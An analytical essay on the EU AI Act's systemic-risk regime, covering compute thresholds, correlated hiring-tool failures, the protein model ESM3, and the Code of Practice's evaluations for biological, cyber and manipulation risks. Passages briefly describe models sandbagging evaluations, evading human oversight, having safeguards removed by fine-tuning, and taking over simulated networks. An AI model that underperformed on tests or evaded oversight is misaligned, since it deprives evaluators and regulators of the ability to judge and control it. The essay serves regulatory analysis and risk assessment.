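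The Commission might instead be able to designate a model based on its reach. Under recital 111, a model should also count as having systemic risk if it has a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The number of users is one of the criteria for designating individual models, and Carey mentions a figure of 10,000 registered business users. Ten employers fall far short of that, but a model behind a popular hiring product could reach it.

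However, designation might achieve little. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model can fall into this class only if it also poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), so the specificity condition would still apply. Even if the Commission designated the model because of its reach, the provider's duty would be to assess "systemic risks", which might not include shared screening errors under the same definition.

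If the ten tools run on a frontier model, its provider already has to comply with Article 55. A lawyer could argue that the best models attract the most customers, so they carry a greater risk of correlated failure. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination, pointing to wider deployment of advanced models and greater trust in them. In its published Q&A, the European Commission also treats the compute threshold as a sign that a model could have a significant impact through its reach. This argument is reasonable, but popularity also depends on price, and a cheap older model may be used in more products than the best one.

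The hardest case is ten separate models with the same blind spot. Each provider could assess its own model thoroughly and find an acceptable error rate. Only someone who compared the models would see the danger, and neither Article 55 nor the high-risk rules require providers to compare them.

Carey identifies a further gap for uses that are not high-risk. A firm that builds an ordinary product on a model with systemic risk may have few duties beyond transparency, even though the harm reaches people through its product. He accepts that giving such firms more duties could overburden small companies and scatter responsibility for managing risk.

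### Correlated failure and the seven requirements

The seven requirements would probably not lead anyone to this problem. Robustness includes reproducibility, and a shared error is reproducible. Diversity, in the HLEG's sense, concerns people, not the variety of models on the market. A developer who considered the effects on society might think of exclusion from work, but would normally consider only its own tool and not what the other nine employers are using.

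The requirements also apply at the wrong level, because they concern one system at a time and correlation is a property of a group of systems. Correlation can appear or disappear after release when customers change suppliers, even if the tool an assessor examined stays the same. The supplier of a shared model can at least see how many customers it has, but the maker of one tool usually knows much less about the other tools.

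Human oversight largely determines whether the tools could meet all seven requirements and still leave the risk unchanged. Suppose recruiters review every rejection and independently rescue half of the applicants whom the shared model wrongly rejects. The chance that all ten employers turn a qualified applicant away falls from one in ten to about one in 10,000. Effective oversight reduces correlated failure far more than the accuracy of any single tool suggests, because it restores the independence that the shared model removed. But this works only if recruiters disagree with the tool and with each other. If they mostly trust the ranking, or share prejudices, the tools can have every required oversight feature and still shut out nearly the same people. Redress helps less, because each rejection looks ordinary and the applicant cannot see the pattern.

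The systemic-risk rules are better in that they place duties on the developer of a model that many others use, and the Code mentions reach and compounding effects. But the rules still do little about correlated failure, because they exclude most models that are not at the frontier and probably also exclude risks that weaker models pose to the same degree. The change that Hacker and colleagues propose would remove the second exclusion and could bring a widely shared model under the rules. It would not be enough to address separate models that fail in the same way. For those, a supervisor would have to compare systems across a whole market, much as financial supervisors look for weaknesses that many banks share.

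## Training compute and intended purpose as triggers for legal duties

Lawmakers tied the Article 55 duties mainly to the number of arithmetic operations that training a model will take, because a company can calculate that number in advance. Nobody can know before training how much harm a model might do or how far the harm might spread, so a company cannot tell from the definition of systemic risk alone whether the duties will apply to its next model. The duties for high-risk systems depend on the system's intended purpose, a trigger the Commission had chosen in 2021. A model can set off both triggers or, as may be the case for one that designs proteins, neither.

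### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

Article 51 sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. For point (a), the text on ai-act-law.eu, an online copy of the Act, gives a compute threshold but no benchmark or score. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

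The European Commission explained in its guidelines of July 2025 what this means for a company that plans a large model:

1. *Estimate.* Before the main training run, the provider estimates the total compute. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.
2. *Notify.* Once the provider knows that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.
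3. *Contest.* The provider may argue in its notification that this particular model poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts.
4. *Wait for a decision.* The Commission hears the provider before it rejects the arguments. The duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

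A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, which becomes easier as the most advanced models move further past the fixed threshold. It can also argue that a very capable model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. This is sensible, because a provider exempted from Article 55 because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty under that article to maintain them.

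The Commission classifies a model as having systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and leaves the provider to prove that the risk is absent. Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 as requiring that the model also pose a systemic risk. The two sides disagree largely about who has to prove whether the risk exists, which would matter most for a capable model whose dangers nobody has studied yet.

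The second route is designation, in which the Commission can act without the provider, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, and the number of business customers and end users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to make a required notification, the Commission can also designate the model and fine the provider.

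A provider has to notify the Commission only when a model meets a numerical threshold. A model that matched the best ones with less compute would legally fall under Article 55, but nobody would have to report it, so the Commission would have to find it.

The Commission can change the threshold by a *delegated act*, a legal instrument that Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to negotiate. The Digital Omnibus was another opportunity to change it, but CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained in November 2025 that the proposal left an "outdated compute threshold" in place, as Kroet reported. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI after training, still gave 10^25 as the threshold in force in September 2026, after the Omnibus had become law. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic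 risk. As far as is publicly known, by December 2026 the Commission had not published that list, designated a model under Annex XIII, or changed the threshold. Outsiders therefore have to estimate which models exceed it.

### What counts as training compute

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table gives the main examples from the guidelines. *Synthetic data* are data that a model generates for use in training. In *distillation*, a model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model, which is usually larger.

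| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible |
| Training any existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
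| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

For many large language models, it is enough to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then by six. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

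| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24, below the line |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | about 3.8 × 10^25, above the line |

These figures correspond to two 2024 models in Meta's Llama 3 family, used here only to show the method. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, attributes the same estimate for the larger model to the Austrian regulator RTR. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens, so a developer can reach the threshold by training longer, without making the model bigger.

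A provider can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

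The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that used slightly more than 10^25. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the threshold less exact than it appears.

### General-purpose models and modified models

Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the Act's sense. The guidelines also use training compute to identify general-purpose models, but with a much lower threshold. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations.

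This figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech passes the numerical test, but it does only one thing, so it is not general-purpose. The Commission also excludes models that only play chess or forecast the weather. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks.

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A firm that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties in Article 55. For other general-purpose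 models, the firm's duties cover only the modification.

The one-third rule protects small firms from duties they could not carry out, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. For the 405-billion-parameter model, reaching a third of the original compute would require training on another 5.2 trillion tokens. By the same formula, fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens to make it answer questions it had refused takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the original compute. This fine-tuning could make the model much more useful to an attacker, but whoever did it would not become a provider under the rule.

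The Commission justified the rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. For small modifications, the original provider remains responsible and should consider how easily others could remove its safeguards. The duty probably belongs with the original provider, since an attacker would ignore a duty placed on whoever modifies the model. But if the original provider has released the parameters for download, it can do little about what others do with them.

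The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications may meet the one-third criterion at present and described it as "primarily forward-looking".

### One model in a CV-screening tool and a chatbot

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations and offers it as a chatbot. Another firm uses the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The two products have the same parameters, but different duties apply to them.

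| | CV-screening tool | General chatbot | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended purpose: selecting applicants | Direct contact with people | Training compute above 10^25 |
| Who has the duties | Mainly the firm that sells the tool, and employers that use it | The company that offers the chatbot | The model's developer |
| Main duties | High-risk requirements, such as human oversight and data quality | Disclosure that users are dealing with AI | Documentation, and assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |
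| Apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

The chatbot is not high-risk, because its provider offers it for general use. It still has to identify itself as a machine, and a company that ignores the disclosure rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

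The duties for the model come first, both in the calendar and in the technology's development. The developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when neither product exists. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many kinds of machine. An inspector can check such a model before anyone has decided what to build with it.

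Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos model as general-purpose. According to Mondaq, the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws seems to come from its general ability to understand and change complex software. A regulator who looked only at the model's stated purpose would see a tool for programming and similar work, which is not on the high-risk list, and might learn how useful it is to attackers only after its release.

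Training compute does not indicate which harms to look for. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations could investigate cyber-attacks and biological weapons thoroughly without learning that the model ranks job applicants unfairly. The firm that sells the screening tool can use its intended purpose to identify the people at risk, the relevant data and a suitable measure of accuracy.

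European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) states that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. This is a fair description of the aim, but in practice the Act uses intended purpose as a proxy for a system's risk and training compute as a proxy for a model's capability.

Intended purpose is easier to evade than training compute because it depends partly on what people say a system is for. A recruiter could paste CVs into a chatbot and ask it to rank them. The final Act is clearer about such changes of purpose than the 2021 proposal. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The recruiter would then have duties that only the model's developer could meet, and the authorities might never find out. According to Kontosis, cited in *Beyond Training*,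 the rules on general-purpose models leave accountability for harm at this later stage substantially unresolved.

The compute trigger has its own weakness, because most of the model duties apply only if the provider places the model on the Union market. The Commission interprets this condition broadly, and counts a model that a company uses only for internal processes if these are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the Union. A model that a laboratory uses purely for its own research may still fall outside the duties, however much compute it took. The HLEG's second requirement covered risky development whether or not a product would follow.

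### The protein model ESM3

ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, predicts and designs proteins. A user enters partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to look for new treatments and vaccines. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also help someone make a biological weapon, and that its provider should have to assess that danger. They conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

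Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from the intention to the release of the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Their ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not laboratory tests. They also cite Peppin and others, who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The danger is plausible but unproven. This uncertainty is only a limited objection to applying Article 55, because the article begins with a duty to assess risks, and an assessment is most useful when specialists disagree.

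The main legal obstacle to applying these rules to ESM3 is the requirement that a model be general. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But recital 99's examples of generated content are text, audio, images and video, and the Commission's guidelines require a model to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates sequences of amino acids. The guidelines also exclude models that only simulate physical systems, a description that fits ESM3 fairly well.

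Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 performs many different tasks with proteins. The guidelines allow exceptional cases, so the Commission could make this argument. But the argument is hard to defend, because the same reasoning would make a weather model general-purpose if it could forecast rain, wind and floods.

The compute figure is also doubtful. The paper lists 1.4 billion parameters, 771 billion tokens and 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version. By the usual formula, one pass through those data would take 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. Even ten passes would take fewer than 10^23. The published figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would reach that total in a little over two passes.

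This matters because anyone can download the smallest version, and the argument about misuse is mostly about that version. The larger versions are available only through an online service with safety filters. If the formula is roughly right, the open model fails both parts of the Commission's test for general-purpose models, while the largest one fails only the part about language. Neither model's training compute comes near 10^25 floating-point operations.

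Annex XIII's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so lawmakers evidently had models like ESM3 in mind. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would first have to decide that ESM3 is one. It would also have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and leading the field in protein design may not be enough. Article 2(6) is another obstacle because it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, though it may not fully cover ESM3, which has some commercial licences.

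Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret generality broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could remove the language condition from its guidelines, or add a test for models that do many tasks within one field.
- Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a dangerous model need not be general-purpose.
- The Union could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

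They prefer a designation together with new guidelines because the Commission could issue both without new legislation. An amendment would take longer but fit the problem better, because the danger of a protein model depends on what it can do with proteins, regardless of whether it can also write text.

A trigger based on intended purpose would not have covered ESM3 either, because protein design is not among the sensitive uses on the high-risk list. The seven requirements would have done better here, because the HLEG's wording on dual use sets no condition about generality or compute. The systemic-risk rules describe the danger of biological weapons far more precisely, but they probably do not apply to ESM3.

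### Objections to a compute threshold

ESM3 is an unusual case, since most objections to the threshold concern ordinary language models. The oldest objection is that algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds but accepts that better architectures and training methods would soon make any fixed figure outdated. Developers need fewer operations each year to get the same abilities, so a model below the 10^25 threshold may now be more dangerous than one above it in 2024.

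The number of models above the 10^25 threshold is also growing, as chips become faster and large clusters more common. At the rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could in principle reach the threshold in less than two and a half days. There is no official count of models above it. The drafters of the Code estimated only the number of providers, and one provider may have several models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for automatic updates.

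The compute threshold should fall if dangerous abilities require less compute, but rise if too many unremarkable models exceed it. A single number cannot do both, and CCIA's complaint that the threshold is outdated addresses only the second problem.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, can greatly improve a model after pre-training. This is a less serious objection to the compute threshold than it seems, because the guidelines count any computation that updates the parameters. They would probably also count the compute used to generate the attempts, as private synthetic data, even when the developer discards most of them. But a developer may not know at the start how much of this training it will do, so a model could cross the threshold months after its release. This is why developers must keep monitoring the total.

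Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations. A parent model with 400 billion parameters privately generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10^23. The total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, even if the parent took 10^26 operations to train, because the guidelines exclude the parent's training. Yet the smaller model may have learned much of what the parent can do. The guidelines are less clear about a company that distils its own model, because they also treat all later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle.

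The most serious gap concerns *inference-time compute*, the computation a model uses while it answers. Given more time, a model can solve harder problems without any increase in its training compute. *Beyond Training* notes that the Act's threshold does not address this. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. The guidelines partly address reuse and expansion by counting the compute used to train any reused parameters, but they have no comparable rule for inference.

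The European Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and does not claim that it measures danger. It kept compute because a provider can estimate it fairly easily, but promised to keep looking for other criteria. The Commission was advised by a pool of experts, which its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had set up to help categorise models.

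The best argument for using training compute as a trigger is that a company knows the figure early, because it has to budget for compute before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes this argument, describing compute as an objective quantity that allows early intervention. Benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test, and a developer could deliberately make its model perform badly to avoid the rules. An intended purpose also comes later, since it does not exist until somebody plans a product.

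Compute is harder to fake than a statement of purpose because large training runs need chips, electricity and money. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves. The AI Office can now demand the documents behind these figures, though Mondaq's account of its first formal requests does not mention compute estimates. That account dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

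Defenders of the threshold can also reply that it creates only a presumption, since a harmless model above it can leave the category and the Commission can add a dangerous model below it. The first correction is likely to work better than the second. A company whose model is wrongly included has a strong reason to object and a procedure for doing so, while a company whose model is wrongly left out has no reason to come forward, and the Commission may not know that the model deserves attention. This favors keeping the threshold low, even if more providers have to contest the presumption, at least until the AI Office regularly tests models below the threshold.

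## The Code of Practice and its specified risks from weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation

Once a model exceeds 10^25 operations, its provider normally has to work out which harms to look for and how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure in ten commitments. Signatories identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they reduce the risks and repeat the process. They must complete this cycle at least once before releasing the model.

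### From framework to model report

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a general-purpose model to write letters and code and answer questions about biology. The company has to find out, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk in all its models. The framework includes the levels of risk at which the company will act, the safeguards for each level, and a forecast of when its models will reach the next one. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about M, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

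The company identifies M's risks in two ways. First, it carries out an open-ended search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This search might reveal a risk to public mental health if millions of people come to rely on the chatbot for company. Second, it must assess four specified risks, whatever the search finds. These include the risk from biological weapons, which the company must assess even if it considers an attack improbable.

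For each risk, the company develops scenarios. In one, a person with no laboratory experience relies on M for guidance at every stage. In another, a trained biologist uses M to solve a few problems that would otherwise take months. These scenarios need different tests because the novice needs clear explanations and the expert needs rare knowledge.

The company then gathers evidence by reviewing the scientific literature and the abilities of competing models, and by testing M itself. Testers can use sets of questions, adversarial testing or *human uplift studies*, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. They need a version of M with as few safeguards as possible, and they must be at least as good at getting help from it as the attackers in the scenario. They also have to guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model detects a test and deliberately performs badly. *Regulating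 AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers must bring out what a model can do in practice, including when it is part of a larger system, so testing M only as a plain chatbot would not be enough. Finally, the company estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. A rating such as "moderate" can be sufficient in place of a number.

The company compares the result with its *risk tiers*. For the four specified risks, these tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, contains a possible tier for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if its expert-level guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Nobody can test this directly, so METR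 compares the model with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers decided in 2025, as a precaution, that these models might have reached a similar level. A model with similar results on biology benchmarks presumably belongs in the tier as well.

If M scores that high, the company has to define a higher tier and show that M falls below it. For this higher tier, METR suggests a model that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The tiers are only examples, and METR warns that its safeguards may not be sufficient for them.

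If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue M's development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it. It must also allow a safety margin in case its tests underestimated M. In METR's example, the safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking the identity of users who want advanced help with biology. Testers spend thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards in general. The company also protects M's parameters against theft and does not offer them for download.

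The company must explain in a *model report* for the AI Office why M's risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Independent external evaluators must also have tested M, unless M is no riskier than a model the company has already assessed or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must monitor M and keep giving outside evaluators free access to it. The company normally updates the report at least every six months while M is among its most capable models.

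The rule against going ahead is the Code's largest advance on the older texts. It requires developers to hold a model back at a certain point, which each company chooses for itself. Neither the HLEG's guidelines nor Parliament's Article 28b set such a point.

### Biological weapons

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally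 block dangerous answers.

The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but not a moderate one.

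Novices gained much more from similar models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where they worked on computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours. The contrast suggests that written advice does not easily make up for a lack of manual skill. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The company in the example could cite the trial to argue that M does not belong in METR's tier, since METR accepts that laboratory evidence could overturn its comparison. This argument is weak if M is a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Among participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, and real attackers might get more out of the same models. A new trial with M would give better evidence but take a long time. The laboratory work alone took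 eight weeks, about twice the 20 business days that the Code gives as an adequate minimum for most evaluations, and two newer models came out in that time. Companies that release models every few months will usually have to rely on faster and less realistic tests.

The trial also shows why most of the seven requirements do not help with this risk. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. A more accurate model would have come closer to the HLEG's standard for accuracy, but it would also have been more useful to an attacker. M could also explain its answers clearly, protect its users' data and treat them fairly without becoming less dangerous.

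The HLEG's wording on dual use and malicious actors is the exception, because it leads developers to this risk. On a strict reading, a system that gives real help with a weapon fails the requirement of technical robustness and safety, however accurate it is. But accuracy is part of the same requirement, and the group gave developers no way to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, or how much help to an attacker is too much.

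The Code's scenarios, tests and tiers address these questions. Lawmakers could have attached a similar procedure to the HLEG's wording and made it binding on model developers. For biological weapons, they needed a method and a different party to bind more than a new idea. For specialised protein models such as ESM3, the new category is even a step back from the wording on dual use.

### Cyber-attacks

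Cyber-attacks are easier to test than biological ones, because a model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called "The Last Ones". AISI says the network has about 20 computers, and a model has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In tests that AISI reported in May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The new version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-guarded company.

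An earlier version of Mythos Preview had succeeded at "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, an improvement this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The success at "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress. If a model can gain new abilities without getting a new name, an assessment at release is not enough. The Code deals with this by requiring lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life and a new report when its capabilities change materially.

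METR's example framework has two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lower tier if it solves half of the offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the higher tier if it solves half of those that would take 40 hours. By this rough measure, the new Mythos Preview is above the lower tier's threshold, because it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a 20-hour attack, but this result doesn't show whether it reaches the higher tier. METR's safeguards for the lower tier are identity checks, monitoring and refusals. For the higher tier, METR would limit the relevant abilities to carefully vetted users.

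A single simulation could not settle the classification, but the comparison shows what a measurable tier adds. The HLEG's requirement has no comparable tier. It treats cybersecurity mainly as protecting the developer's own system from attack. Its mention of dual use should also prompt a developer to consider attacks on others. However, people who repair software want models that reliably find security flaws, so a developer working through the list would have good reasons to improve this ability and only the phrase "dual use" to suggest caution.

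A model could therefore be robust, well documented and supervised by its buyer, and still be very useful to an attacker who opens an account. As with biological weapons, it would fail the list only if someone applied the wording on dual use strictly.

The Code covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so a developer could reasonably exclude simple fraud or an attack on a single clinic. The safeguards on M also lose much of their value once attackers can download an equally capable model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose parameters are freely available, got as far in "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older. If this gap is typical, the main benefit of a developer's safeguards is that they give defenders several months to repair their systems. A duty limited to frontier models cannot provide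 much more than that.

The Code applies this reasoning to theft. A signatory does not have to follow the chapter's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

### Manipulation

The HLEG's list covers manipulation more directly than any other specified risk. Its first requirement, human agency and oversight, names manipulation and deception as threats to individual autonomy, and its sixth covers effects on democracy. Under the first requirement, developers consider unfair influence on individuals, while the Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Hacker and colleagues note that harmful manipulation is the only specified risk that refers to fundamental rights, and that it partly overlaps with the Digital Services Act.

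Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well models persuade across four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI model that tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated.

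Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

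The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling them apart. Meeting the HLEG's accuracy requirement therefore does not necessarily make a model less persuasive. Disclosure may not help much either, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not weaken their effect. A system could meet both requirements and still give one side of a political contest a large advantage.

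Whether this would be manipulation is debatable. Giving people true information about a charity is not harmful, and the study measured persuasion rather than distortion. The models' effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger's chatbot. The danger depends heavily on how many people a campaign can reach and how often. A two-point shift hardly matters for one person, but it could decide a close vote if one side reached most of the electorate shortly beforehand.

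The HLEG's sixth requirement directs developers to consider this kind of harm, but a developer assessing one system would know little about the scale of a campaign. The company that runs the underlying model is better placed to judge it, because it can look for thousands of similar conversations across its customers' accounts. The company can't do this if customers download the model and run it themselves.

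The Code's procedure is harder to apply to manipulation than to weapons or cyber-attacks. Signatories need a measurable tier, and the August 2025 version of METR's framework suggested safeguards for manipulation but left the tier blank. The models in the study already persuade better than professionals, which would have been an obvious threshold. A company would have to define a higher tier, and it is not clear what that would be. The study's AI persuaders also included ChatGPT-4o, which was far behind the frontier by 2026. If older models persuade nearly as well as new ones, lawyers could question whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code avoids part of this difficulty by specifying the risk in advance, but the Act's definition still takes precedence over the Code.

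The list had already identified the harm of manipulation and much of its social dimension. The Code adds a duty for the developer to look for that harm across a whole population, but so far there is no established way to measure the result.

### The seven requirements as sources of risk

Appendix 1.3 of the European Commission's chapter lists possible *sources* of systemic risk, and includes much of the HLEG's list. The appendix covers what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances in which people use it. The table compares the seven requirements with the closest items in the Code.

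| Requirement of 2019 | Closest items in the Code |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | The level of human oversight; a model's ability to evade it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Unreliable performance; safeguards that an attacker can remove; weak security |
| Privacy and data governance | No source of its own, but Appendix 1.1 gives privacy as an example of what may be at risk |
| Transparency | Weak explainability or transparency; a tendency to obscure sources of information |
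| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Discriminatory bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that a model may affect |
| Accountability | No source of its own, but Commitment 8 requires clear responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the company |

The HLEG treated an explainable and unbiased system as a goal in its own right. Under the Code, a company instead uses weak explainability and bias as evidence when judging how probable or severe a systemic risk is.

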